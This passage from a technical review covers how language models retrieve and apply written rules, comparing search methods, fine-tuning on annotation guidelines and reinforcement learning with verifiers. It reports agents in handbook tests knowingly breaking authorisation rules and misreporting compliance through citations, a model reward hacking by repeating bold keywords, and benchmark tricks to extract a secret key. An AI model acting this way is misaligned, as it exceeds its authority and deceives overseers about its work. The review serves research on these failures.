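The study by Zheng and colleagues measures that risk on real law. Its 6,853 yes-or-no questions come from a database of eviction law, for which legal researchers looked up the supporting statutes by hand. BM25 placed at least one of those statutes among its top ten results for 40.8% of questions. The best embedding model did so for 65.3%, but it found all the listed statutes for only 35.8%. A fair estimate of its success rate lies between 35.8% and 65.3%, because some of the listed statutes support a broader question from which the researchers derived several narrower ones.

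GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 48.2% of the questions correctly with no statute, 71.7% with retrieved text and 78.0% with the correct statute. Retrieval produced about four-fifths of the improvement that the correct statute did. But GPT-4o mini still scored 68.5% when the researchers replaced the retrieved text with an older model's guess at what the law said, so most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on finding the actual statute.

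Search did much worse on questions from practice tests for the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass. With reasoning added to the query, the embedding model that did best on the housing questions placed the supporting passage in its top ten for only 14% of the bar exam questions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 49.7% with no passage, 50.2% with retrieved text and 62.8% with the correct passage.

### Why rules are harder to find than facts

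A question about a fact usually shares words with the sentence that answers it. Zheng and colleagues measured the average word similarity between question and passage on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.27 in Natural Questions, a standard test of factual search, but only 0.09 for housing law and 0.07 for the bar exam. Rules are written in general terms, so they may not use the words that describe a particular case. One bar exam question concerns a newspaper that printed rumours about a woman's parentage, but the passage that answers it discusses defences to a claim of "public disclosure" and mentions neither newspapers nor parents.

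Even when one clause resembles the case, the clauses that modify it may not. In the invented baggage policy, the clause that charges only the higher surcharge need not mention pounds or inches, so a search for a heavy, oversize bag can miss it and lead to the $300 error. A search can also miss definitions and rules of priority, because drafters write them once for many clauses. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on company handbooks in which a procedure in section 12 may depend on an authority defined in section 4, a template in section 18 and a deadline in section 9.

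*Policy Central* (2026), a study of contradictions and duplicates in police policies, traces the difficulty to the fact that two rules can conflict in what they require while sharing very little wording. A system that retrieved similar rules and then had a model judge them hit a limit that changing the search method or the judge did not raise. The same reasoning should apply to exceptions, since an exception contradicts the general rule in the cases it covers.

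Some rules become relevant only after the model has applied an earlier one. In Yu and colleagues' store of invented rules, a happy person goes to the forest, and anyone who enters a forest catches fire. A question about what happens to a happy person contains nothing that would lead a search to the rule about fire, so the system has to apply the first rule and then search again.

Users may not notice when a search has missed something. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, built a question-answering system for 947 AI policy documents. Training the search model on the domain improved its retrieval scores but didn't consistently improve the answers. When the collection lacked the relevant document, better search sometimes led to more confident false answers. A missing exception could well have the same effect, because the general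 rule looks complete without it.

### Searching by more than resemblance

One way developers can reduce these failures is to have the model reason before searching. Zheng and colleagues had a model identify the legal issue and the likely rule, then added the model's text to the query. On housing law, this raised BM25's success rate from 40.8% to 51.1% and the best embedding model's from 65.3% to 68.8%. The added text can help even when it contains errors. In the newspaper case, the model wrongly suggested that truth might be a defence, but it also named the category "public disclosure of private facts", which is close to the wording of the passage.

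*RuleRAG* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds a rule to the query to guide the search. These rules are regularities extracted from databases of facts, for example that a company's share price tends to rise when it merges with an influential company. They help a model find and interpret evidence, but they aren't instructions that anyone has to obey. The table gives averages over five sets of questions, with Llama 2 7B writing the answers.

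| Version | Answer present in the top ten documents (%) | Exact answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| Rules added to the search only | 22.0 | 9.0 |
| Rules added to the search and the final prompt | 22.0 | 12.6 |
| Search and answering models fine-tuned without rules | 56.8 | 23.9 |
| Search and answering models fine-tuned with rules | 67.7 | 36.7 |

The rules helped at both stages, but training helped more. Fine-tuning without any rules produced nearly twice as many exact answers as the best untrained version. The fine-tuned system also did better than ordinary retrieval on rules it hadn't seen in training, so it had learned something about using rules in general. These results are only indirect evidence about policies and statutes, because a regularity has no exceptions clause or order of priority.

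Yu and colleagues trained a model to search again at each step of its reasoning. Their method, DynaRule, stores the rules as vectors inside the model's attention mechanism, and the model produces a special token whenever it needs a new rule. Among 10,000 rules, it ranked a correct one first more than 85% of the time, over 60 points better than the strongest alternative. However, the researchers made sure no rules conflicted, so the test leaves out cases where one rule overrides another.

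Using the structure of a rule book is more promising for exceptions. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes it as standard practice to split long policies by section and retrieve several sections at a time. *RIMRULE* (2026) retrieves rules for agents that use software tools. It first discards any rule whose scope doesn't match the available tools, then compares structured descriptions instead of raw sentences. *CA-RAG* (2026) follows the dependencies between obligations, for example from a transfer of data abroad to the legal basis it requires, and left out fewer obligations than ordinary retrieval. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, found that simply keeping retrieved passages in their original order matched or beat two more elaborate methods, though on general questions rather than rules.

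An organisation could also find the links between its rules in advance. One method in *Policy Central* has a model read every section instead of only similar ones. Checking a police procedure of 54 provisions against 885 sections of two others took 150 seconds and cost $1.60. That would be too slow to run while a customer waits, but it is cheap enough to repeat whenever a rule changes.

The simplest remedy is to retrieve a whole policy. The system then only has to recognise that a case concerns baggage to retrieve the clause about the higher surcharge along with the rest of the policy. Choosing from a short list is also easier for a model. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) reports that even GPT-4 struggled to pick rules from a large unsorted library but often succeeded with ten or fewer. It therefore arranges its rules in a hierarchy and has the model choose a branch at each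 level. The internalised models of Liu and colleagues would depend on similar routing for their policy identifiers.

Routing a case to one policy fails when the case involves several. In one of the bank tasks, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the order matters. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

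### Failures that better search cannot fix

Giving a model the correct documents shows how many of its failures are due to search. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 24.7% of the bank tasks with its best search method and 39.7% when given the documents it needed. Perfect search would therefore have added 15 points, but the model would still have failed 60% of the tasks. On the housing questions, GPT-4o mini lost about 6 points to imperfect search and got another 22% wrong even with the correct statute.

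RuleBench separates the same two kinds of failure by having the model name the rule it chooses. On family relationships and criminal charges, models mostly chose the wrong rule. On harmful texts and everyday reasoning, they tended to choose the right rule but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Sun and colleagues had deliberately made these rules false to keep models from relying on prior knowledge, and some models did not follow them. When GPT-4o was given a single rule that assigned a harmful text to the wrong category, it followed the rule only 8.2% of the time. That rose to 68.4% when two other rules accompanied the false one, so the result is sensitive to the prompt. Still, a company whose policy differs from common practice can't assume that a model will apply the policy just because the search has found it.

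The handbook tests of Panavas and colleagues show that the problem persists in much newer models. Each of the 65 tasks gives an agent a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, which it can read in full. Half of the handbooks are under 15,000 tokens. As of July 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of its attempts. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the leading models' scores, but the missed requirement was often important, such as an approval. In failed attempts, agents typically found the handbook, quoted it and cited the sections they claimed to have followed.

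In two tasks, a model found the relevant rule and then broke it. In the first, a handbook allowed only two named members of staff to authorise a dismissal. When a vice president who was not one of them ordered an employee's dismissal by email, GPT-5.5 searched for written authorisation from either of the two, found none, and carried out the dismissal anyway. In the second, a manager had to approve any unexplained accounting item above $5,000. Claude Opus 4.8 found an approval for a $7,500 item and looked up who had posted it. The junior analyst who had incurred the expense had posted the approval himself, but the model reasoned its way to the false conclusion that he was the finance controller and cleared the item.

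## The case for fine-tuning on worked examples

A model can find the right rule, quote it and still misapply it. The argument for supervised fine-tuning is that such a model lacks practice. A worked example shows how a rule applies to a particular case, including points that the drafters never wrote down. A training set can hold thousands of these examples, while a prompt usually holds a handful. People learn long rules in a similar way. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, describe how people who label texts under a written guideline first practise on a few documents and compare their labels with reference answers. If the labels differ from the answers too often, the project retrains the annotators or, preferably, rewrites the guideline.

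Developers also fine-tune models on tax and fee rules, or so that they follow a policy without needing it in the prompt. But much of the evidence on long specifications comes from annotation, because some annotation projects have published both their guidelines and thousands of labelled texts.

### GPT-4 against fine-tuned models in 2023

Peng and colleagues ran the most extensive early comparison in June 2023, with models that are now well out of date. They chose 18 specification-heavy tasks in which a model labels names, relations, events or emotions in text. In one, event detection on the ACE 2005 collection, the model picks out the word that best expresses each event and labels the event's type. The human annotators' guideline for events runs to 77 pages. The prompt described the task in about 200 tokens and, for most tasks, included eight worked examples.

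GPT-4 did best of the six models tested, but on 10 of the 18 tasks its F1 score was less than half that of the best earlier system. Those earlier systems were fine-tuned models, almost all with fewer than a billion parameters (adjustable weights). On ACE 2005 event detection, GPT-4 scored 33.7 and the best earlier system scored 73.5.

The researchers examined 50 of GPT-4's errors from each of seven tasks. They attributed about 56% to poor reading of the text. In one case, GPT-4 misclassified "John Deere 435" because it overlooked the word "tractor". They attributed about another 29% to misreading the categories. For example, GPT-4 labelled 87% of money transfers as "transactions", although the scheme treats them as different types.

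Another test supported the diagnosis of poor reading. Peng and colleagues took 50 texts that GPT-4 had labelled correctly and changed a few words in each so that the correct label changed. GPT-4 still gave its old answer for 27 of them. For 18 of those 27, it gave the same answer when given the question without any text, so it was probably relying on what it already associated with the names.

To remedy this, they fine-tuned a separate copy of FLAN-UL2, an open Google model with 20 billion parameters, on each task. They also tried instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, and tested each of these copies on the one task left out of its training. The table gives F1 scores for six of the tasks.

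| Task | GPT-4, prompted | FLAN-UL2, prompted | FLAN-UL2, fine-tuned on the task | FLAN-UL2, instruction-tuned on the other tasks | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005 (events) | 33.7 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| FewNERD (66 types of name) | 52.2 | 1.8 | 67.4 | 38.7 | 68.9 |
| TACRED (relations) | 25.2 | 2.9 | 72.7 | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 31.8 | 29.6 | 55.1 | 23.0 | 46.0 |
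| MATRES (order of events in time) | 59.0 | 29.2 | 35.9 | 57.6 | 84.0 |
| MAVEN-Temporal (order of events in time) | 31.3 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 23.4 | 56.0 |

Fine-tuned FLAN-UL2 beat GPT-4 on 16 of the 18 tasks. A model with only 250 million parameters scored 62.2 on ACE 2005 event detection after the same kind of training, so size was not the reason. Peng and colleagues concluded that language models can do such tasks, but that prompting fails to bring out this ability because developers' general training mostly covers tasks with short instructions.

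The instruction-tuning results are their main evidence for the second half of that conclusion. Scores rose on 15 of the 18 held-out tasks. On FewNERD, the score rose from 1.8 to 38.7, although almost none of its 66 types appeared in training. Some of this gain may have little to do with rules. A score near zero suggests that the untrained model could hardly produce an answer in the required format, and practice on 17 similar tasks would correct that. Except on the two tasks about the order of events, the instruction-tuned copies also scored far below the copies trained on the task itself, which suggests that much of what a model needs to learn is found only in the task's own examples.

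### What the 2023 comparison left out

Neither method received the 77 pages of written rules. GPT-4's prompt contained a short description and eight examples. The fine-tuned models were trained on the task's whole training set but without instructions, because Peng and colleagues removed them from the training inputs. The experiment therefore compares eight examples with a full training set, and can't show whether GPT-4 would have followed the rules if they had been in its prompt.

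Peng and colleagues doubted that more detailed prompts would help. When they replaced the bare category names in five prompts with fuller descriptions, F1 fell by 0.2 to 1.4 points on four tasks but rose from 31.2 to 36.9 on the fifth, ACE 2005 event detection. Each test used only 100 texts, so the small losses could easily be chance, and even the gain is uncertain. They also found that GPT-4 lagged further behind the best earlier systems on tasks with longer specifications. Since the prompts omitted most of each specification, missing information could explain this at least as well as difficulty with long text.

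The results on the two event-ordering tasks fit poorly with the claim that fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompting misses. On MATRES, the fine-tuned model scored 23 points below GPT-4 and well below the copy trained only on other tasks. The problem must lie in this particular training set-up rather than in fine-tuning generally, because a fine-tuned system held the record of 84.0. A developer who fine-tunes a model still has to compare it with the original model given a good prompt.

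### General training and simple rules

Developers use further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chatbot. Peng and colleagues faulted this training for neglecting complicated tasks. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the training could make models worse at following even short rules.

The RULES benchmark has 14 scenarios and 19 rules. Some rules forbid something, such as revealing a secret key, and others require a set reply to a particular message. A short program checks each response. The tests include unrelated conversation, direct requests to break a rule, and tricks. In one trick, the user argues that a ban on "printing" the key doesn't apply because the model is not a printer. The score, out of 10, averages the results for prohibitions and requirements across these three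 kinds of test.

Meta's Llama 2 7B scored 6.11 as a base model and 4.33 as the official chat model, and Google's Gemma 7B fell from 5.79 to 3.65. Scores for required replies fell most. In unrelated conversation, Gemma's score for them dropped from 6.96 to 0.68, while its score for respecting prohibitions stayed above 9. The safety training seems to have taught these models to hold back, which helps with prohibitions but not when a rule requires an action. Most fine-tuned versions that hobbyists released also scored below their base models, although some of the larger ones improved.

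These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024, and even then the harm was not inevitable. GPT-4 had also been through general training, and it came first with 9.54.

Mu and colleagues then fine-tuned three chat models on 475 conversations in which a user asks the model to break a rule and it refuses. Llama 2 7B Chat's score rose from 4.33 to 8.28, and the scores of two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose by 3.2 and 3.8 points. The models also resisted tricks much better, although the training conversations contained none. But the training conversations closely resembled one of the test sets, and Mu and colleagues call the set-up too idealised to show how well the training would generalise. The gains were also uneven, as one of the Mistral models gave required replies more often when users asked it to break a rule or tried to trick it, but its score for giving required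 replies in unrelated conversation rose only from 1.92 to 2.04.

The Llama 2 base model made a similar gain without further training when it wrote 32 responses to each message and the benchmark's own checking program picked the best. The score rose by about 3.3 points, but this took 32 times as much computation. A real system would need its own way to recognise a compliant response, and any errors in that check would reduce the gain. A few lines of code can check compliance with rules as simple as these, but not with a 77-page guideline.

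### Newer models with the annotators' guidelines

Experiments since 2025 have included the annotation guidelines that the 2023 prompts left out. In *R1-RE*, Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put an annotation guide in the prompt for SemEval-2010, one of the 18 tasks that Peng and colleagues used, in which the model names the relation between two marked words. In a sentence about a speech on child labour, for example, the relation is between a message and its topic. Kim and colleagues put the human annotators' original guidelines in the prompt for three biomedical collections, in which the model marks the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities.

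| Task | Best prompted model, with guideline | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2010, public | 81.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 92.4 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Mental illness relations, private | 71.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 90.4 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| NCBI Disease | 73 (GPT-5) | about 92 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 85 (GPT-5) | about 94 for chemicals, 91 for diseases |
| BioRED | 76 (GPT-5) | about 89 |

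(The relation tasks report accuracy and the biomedical ones F1.)

The gap has narrowed but not closed. On SemEval-2010, GPT-4 trailed the best fine-tuned system by more than 50 points of F1 in 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later trailed a small fine-tuned model by 11 points of accuracy. Part of that progress may be illusory, because SemEval-2010 has been public for years and models may have seen its answers in training. Dai and colleagues suspect this, and they found a gap of 19 points on their private data. The biomedical comparison is less exact because the fine-tuned scores come from earlier publications that used the official test sets, while Kim and colleagues tested on other documents. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may well be closer to fine-tuned performance.

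Guidelines made a large difference on some tasks, contrary to what the 2023 test of longer descriptions suggested. GPT-5 scored 46 on NCBI Disease with only a minimal prompt, and adding the guideline raised its score by 27 points. The gains were smaller on BC5CDR (5 points) and BioRED (2 points). Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to conventions that medical knowledge alone can't settle, such as exactly where a disease name begins and ends. With the guideline in the prompt, using each model's reasoning version or a higher reasoning setting also raised scores on all three collections, by 1 to 26 points.

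Worked examples in the prompt can also recover much of the benefit of training. In *LLMs as Data Annotators* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B scored 37.4 with no examples on CoNLL 2003, another of the 18 tasks. It scored 78.8 with 25 examples and 88.1 when a search chose the 25 most relevant to each text, against a human benchmark of 92.1. On a job skills dataset, the same method scored only 26.6, against a human benchmark of 54.8.

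Another approach uses the examples to improve the written rules. Kim and colleagues had a model compare its own labels with the reference answers on ten documents, find its most common kind of mistake, and add a rule to the guideline to prevent it. GPT-5 had been missing conditions that appear in a list of a patient's symptoms, so the new rule was to mark each one. Such revisions raised F1 by 1 to 3 points, but they also caused some new errors, and ten documents are too few to show every common mistake.

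Revising the written rules may help more when experts take part. According to *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models labelled texts better with a codebook that other models had revised using targeted expert input than with one that experts had spent months refining. A codebook is a social scientist's annotation guideline. Revising one this way takes far less labelled data than fine-tuning, and people can read and correct the result.

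### Guidelines in the training prompt

Developers can include the written guideline in each fine-tuning prompt, so that the model is trained to apply it and may then be able to apply a different one. Dai and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on an unfamiliar relation task by roughly 10 points over fine-tuning without the guideline.

The gains from fine-tuning were still mostly specific to the training task. After training on SemEval-2010, Qwen2.5-7B scored 92.4% on that task but only 49.8% on the private data, with the private task's guide in the prompt. That was better than its 35.2% before training, but well below the 71.1% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored without fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on the same examples transferred better, reaching 65.8% on the private data.

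Srivastava, Pati and Yao (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines*, tested which guidelines are worth including. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ACE 2005 and on RichERE, a related collection with finer event types. Each prompt asked about one type of event. Some versions also included a description of that type, written either by the human annotators or by GPT-4o, which worked from 10 texts with the event and 15 without it. The table gives F1 for finding events and naming their type.

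| Trained on | Tested on | No guideline | Human guideline | GPT-4o guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2005, all examples | ACE 2005 | 84.2 | 56.3 | 80.8 |
| ACE 2005, 2,000 examples | ACE 2005 | 31.6 | 32.6 | 60.3 |
| ACE 2005, 100 examples | ACE 2005 | 37.1 | 29.0 | 29.6 |
| RichERE, all examples | RichERE | 42.3 | none exists | 75.4 |
| ACE 2005, all examples | RichERE | 37.2 | none exists | 64.9 |

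(Training in all these cases also included texts in which the event in question did not occur.)

When trained on all of the ACE 2005 data, the model did best with no guideline, presumably because the examples already marked the boundaries between categories. Guidelines from GPT-4o helped greatly when there were 2,000 examples, or when the model had to move from one set of categories to another. With 100 examples, they did not help on ACE 2005. But the scores are noisy, because without guidelines the model did better with 100 examples than with 2,000.

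The human guidelines' poor results are weak evidence about long specifications, because these guidelines averaged only 108 tokens per event type. Srivastava and colleagues point out that they also leave out contrasts between neighbouring types. Moving a person to another country might count as "transport" or "extradition", and the human description of transport doesn't mention that only extradition is a legal process. The GPT-4o versions include such contrasts. They also came in five wordings for each event type, which kept the model from memorising one text. Because GPT-4o wrote them from labelled examples, they contain information that the human descriptions lacked, so the two sets differ in more than style.

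### Learning the rule or the annotators' habits

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and people don't always agree on what a guideline requires. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, had five professional annotators label each of 1,500 items in seven collections. The researchers first ran a trial round, answered the annotators' questions and clarified the guidelines. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, agreement still ranged from 83.5 for sorting billing records into 31 categories to 38.8 for a yes-or-no question about the privacy of medical information.

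Where a rule leaves room for judgement, a fine-tuned model can raise its score by learning which reading the annotators usually chose. That is useful if the organisation wants exactly those judgements, but it differs from following the text. Prompts refined on labelled examples can encode the same preferences. *CALICO* (2026) describes a system that rewrites prompts to match a person's labels, and its analysis suggests that the new prompts captured that person's own interpretations as well as general clarifications of the codebook. Ke and colleagues used 200 labelled items per task to refine the prompts of a group of cooperating models, and brought agreement within about two points of the human level on average. They changed no weights, so labelled examples can help even a developer who never fine-tunes.

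A model can also score well without applying the rules reliably. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on a codebook for political events. Under its rules, a prisoner who announces a hunger strike "threatens", one who carries it out "protests", and one who ends it "yields". Given only the category names, the models averaged a macro-F1 of 45.7, a score that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average to 63.3. But reversing only the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the answers.

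*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether fine-tuning teaches the written rule. The researchers took codebooks for three collections of political texts and moved every definition to a different label. If the label "rally" now has the definition of a march, a model that follows the codebook should label a march "rally". Before fine-tuning, Mistral 7B followed the new definitions in 3% to 13% of its answers and kept to the old ones in 21% to 56%. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the original human labels and repeated the test. The table gives the change in percentage points.

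| Texts | Model | Followed the new definitions | Kept to the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | Mistral 7B | −3.9 | +10.8 |
| US protests | Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 | +9.9 |
| Violence in Pakistan | Mistral 7B | −0.2 | +29.4 |
| Violence in Pakistan | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.2 | +19.0 |
| Party platforms | Mistral 7B | −0.1 | +7.8 |
| Party platforms | Llama 3.1 8B | +2.0 | +4.6 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy under the original codebook in all six cases, so it would have looked successful on an ordinary test. The training examples always paired a label with its usual meaning, so the models learned that pairing. The test with new definitions is artificial, since no sensible codebook would call a march a rally, and the fine-tuned models are small ones from 2023 and 2024. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model that the researchers did not fine-tune, followed the new definitions more often on two of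 the three collections, but in only about a quarter of its answers.

A real revision would be less perverse, but a model might still fail to follow it if the revision changed what a familiar label covers. Worked examples in the prompt can also override a revised definition if nobody has updated them. When Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the reassigned definitions along with 8 to 20 similar texts that still carried their old labels, its F1 under the new definitions was only about 2 out of 100. When they relabelled the same texts to match, its F1 rose to between 49 and 70, depending on the collection.

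## The case for reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on finished answers, which somebody has to produce. The model may also learn a fixed pairing of cases and answers instead of applying the rule, as happened in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Reinforcement learning needs only a verifier that can score the model's own attempts. An airline with a correct fee calculator could train a model on thousands of invented passengers without writing out the working for any of them.

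A second argument for RL is that it may prepare models for rule changes better than SFT does. If the reward depends on answering correctly under whatever rule is in the prompt, the model may learn to read rules in general, while SFT may teach it only the rules in its examples. Researchers have disputed this since early 2025.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) gives each attempt in a group an advantage. For attempt i, it is

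Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Take the member in the invented baggage policy who owes $200, and suppose that four attempts give $200, $300, $240 and $150. The verifier awards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Training then changes the weights to increase the average, over all tokens in all attempts, of

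min(w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where w is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The clip function confines w to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to change the model too far in one update.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the signal doesn't distinguish correct steps from mistaken ones. The $300 and $240 answers come from different mistakes but get the same penalty. A model that left out the overweight surcharge would still reach the correct total, 0 + 50 + 150 = $200, and get the full reward. Only other cases, such as a bag that is heavy but not oversize, would expose the error.

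### Groups in which every attempt fails

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The same is true if all four succeed. For a model that succeeds with probability p, a group of G independent attempts contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ.

Suppose an answer needs ten rule applications and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It then gets the whole answer right about 0.6% of the time, and about 9% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct answer. If the model gets each application right 90% of the time, nearly every group will contain one. For a hard specification, RL therefore needs a capable starting model, or some SFT first.

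Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried RL directly on a base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, and every run failed to improve. The model's responses were so long and rambling that the verifier could not extract an answer. RL worked after SFT had fixed the format, but after too much SFT, it could not restore the model's ability to handle a changed rule. In their survey of fine-tuning for reasoning models, Yu and colleagues cite evidence that early SFT checkpoints make better starting points for RL. They also cite a reanalysis in which plain SFT followed by RL beat more elaborate combinations once researchers had corrected bugs in the training software.

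Developers can check in advance whether a model succeeds often enough for RL to improve it. *VerIF* (2025) did this by sampling 64 answers per prompt from two fine-tuned models on IFEval. The share of prompts with at least one compliant answer was over 20% higher than the share with a compliant answer on a single attempt, so RL had successes to reinforce.

Partial credit also lets the model learn from a group of attempts even if none is fully correct. If the verifier counts how many requirements each attempt meets, and four attempts meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them, the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. But the model may collect points for easy requirements and neglect the one that matters most, such as an approval.

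### Program verifiers and judge models

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* used program verifiers to train Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The training prompts combined constraints from IFEval with 29 new types. The researchers then tested the model on IFBench, which has 58 constraint types that were not in the training prompts.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (general answer quality) |
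|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After RL with program verifiers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After RL with program verifiers and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

RL that rewards compliance can improve it considerably, unlike the mathematics-only RL that Fu and colleagues tested. Compliance rose on unfamiliar constraints as well as familiar ones.

General quality fell because the programs checked only the constraints. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. Instead of solving the problem, the trained model printed the keywords in bold over and over. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

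To discourage it, the researchers added a reward model, a model trained to predict how much people would like an answer. An answer that earned some reward from the programs gained 1 point if the reward model's score passed a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. General quality mostly recovered, but the model kept only 5 of the 11 points it had gained on IFEval and about 5 of the 19 on IFBench. The two runs also used different group sizes, so the reward model may not explain the whole drop.

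Where a rule calls for judgement, the verifier has to be a judge model that reads the rule. Researchers also use such judges to train models on safety specifications. A judge can detect that a page of bold keywords doesn't answer the question, but training rewards whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes. For example, a judge that treated citations as proof of compliance would reward agents like those of Panavas and colleagues, which cited the handbook even when they failed. If a rule is ambiguous, the model will also learn the judge's interpretation, which may differ from the drafter's. A sensible approach is to use programs to check amounts, dates and required approvals, and a judge only for what remains.

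The same programs can supply training data for other methods, so researchers can test what RL itself adds. The researchers used them to build pairs of compliant and non-compliant answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair without generating new attempts. On the same prompts, GRPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 1 to 3 on IFBench, so most of RL's advantage was on familiar types of constraint. RL also had a practical benefit on hard prompts, where DPO had few compliant answers to learn from. The five models that supplied answers for the DPO pairs met every constraint 6% to 26% of the time, and 2% of their fully compliant answers were to prompts with five constraints.

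Variety in the training prompts also mattered. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, even though no test prompt had more than three. A model trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 did worse on limits between 1 and 20 than one whose training covered both ranges. An airline might likewise train its model on many invented surcharges, not just the current $150.

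### Training on rules supplied in the prompt

Following a one-line constraint takes little reasoning from rule to conclusion. In *RuleReasoner*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Liu, Li and Zheng (2025) trained small Qwen3 models on puzzles that require more. Their data include about 28,600 training problems from eight existing collections, and each prompt supplies the rules or premises. In one problem, cold things are green, green things are smart, and smart things are furry. Dave is cold, so Dave must be furry. Before training, the model answered "Unknown", because another rule made furry things white and it treated this as contradicting the fact that Dave was blue. After training, it followed the chain to the correct answer.

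The verifier awards 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. The model makes 64 attempts at each problem. The researchers shuffle the rules so that the model can't rely on their order.

Three of the eight collections supply 84% of the problems, while two supply fewer than 300 each. Ordinary sampling would spend most of the training on a few kinds of puzzle, including some that the model already solves. RuleReasoner instead keeps a running average reward R for each collection, and draws problems from it in proportion to

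exp((1 − R) / 0.5) + 0.1.

If there were only two collections, with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the easier one would supply about 24% of the next batch and the harder one 76%. The 0.1 keeps a minimum share of problems coming from collections the model has mastered. DAPO, a rival method, generates attempts first and then discards groups that are all correct or all incorrect, which wastes the computing used to generate them.

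| Qwen3-8B | Training domains (%) | Other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.9 | 66.6 |
| GRPO with ordinary sampling | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| GRPO with sampling by domain (RuleReasoner) | 84.0 | 81.7 |

Plain GRPO did worse than SFT on the training domains but 9 points better on others, and sampling by domain improved both of GRPO's scores. RL also needed less data. With 1% of the data from each domain, GRPO reached about 59% on other domains and SFT about 37%. RuleReasoner beat OpenAI's o1 by 4.1 points on the training domains and 10.4 on the others, though o1 is a 2024 model that had no special training on these puzzles.

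One of the three tests in "other domains" consists of logical-deduction puzzles, which the training data also include, so calling it another domain is generous. RuleReasoner scored 99.6% on that test and 76.6% and 68.9% on the other two. The untrained model's very low scores also make RL seem to have taught it more about rules than it did. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, training on the puzzles raised the model's score from 16.6% to 44.9%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

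The weakest result is on AR-LSAT, a set of US law school entrance test problems with several interacting constraints. RuleReasoner scored 46.8% and plain GRPO 36.3%, but SFT on long chains-of-thought reached 68.6% and o1 98.0%. The average training reward on these problems started at only about 0.11, so many groups probably contained few successes or none. SFT avoids this problem because a stronger model supplies solutions that the student could not have found. Specifications with many interacting clauses may well resemble AR-LSAT more than the puzzle about Dave.

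### Rules in the prompt against RL on the same rules

Meng and Mao (2025), in *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators*, asked whether RL improves on simply giving a model the rules. Their models scored texts, such as student essays, with the aim of matching human scores. First, a larger model proposed scoring rules, made them stricter or more lenient, and kept those that best reproduced the human scores. For the essays, this search recovered five of the six expert-written criteria.

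The researchers then used the rules in two ways. In the first, called Chain-of-Rule, they put a rule in the prompt and told the model to follow it. In the second, they also trained the model with GRPO on pairs of texts, rewarding it both for ranking the two texts in the right order and for giving each a score close to the human one. All results in the table are for the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

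| Task and measure | Model chooses its own criteria | Learned rule in the prompt | RL with learned rules | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
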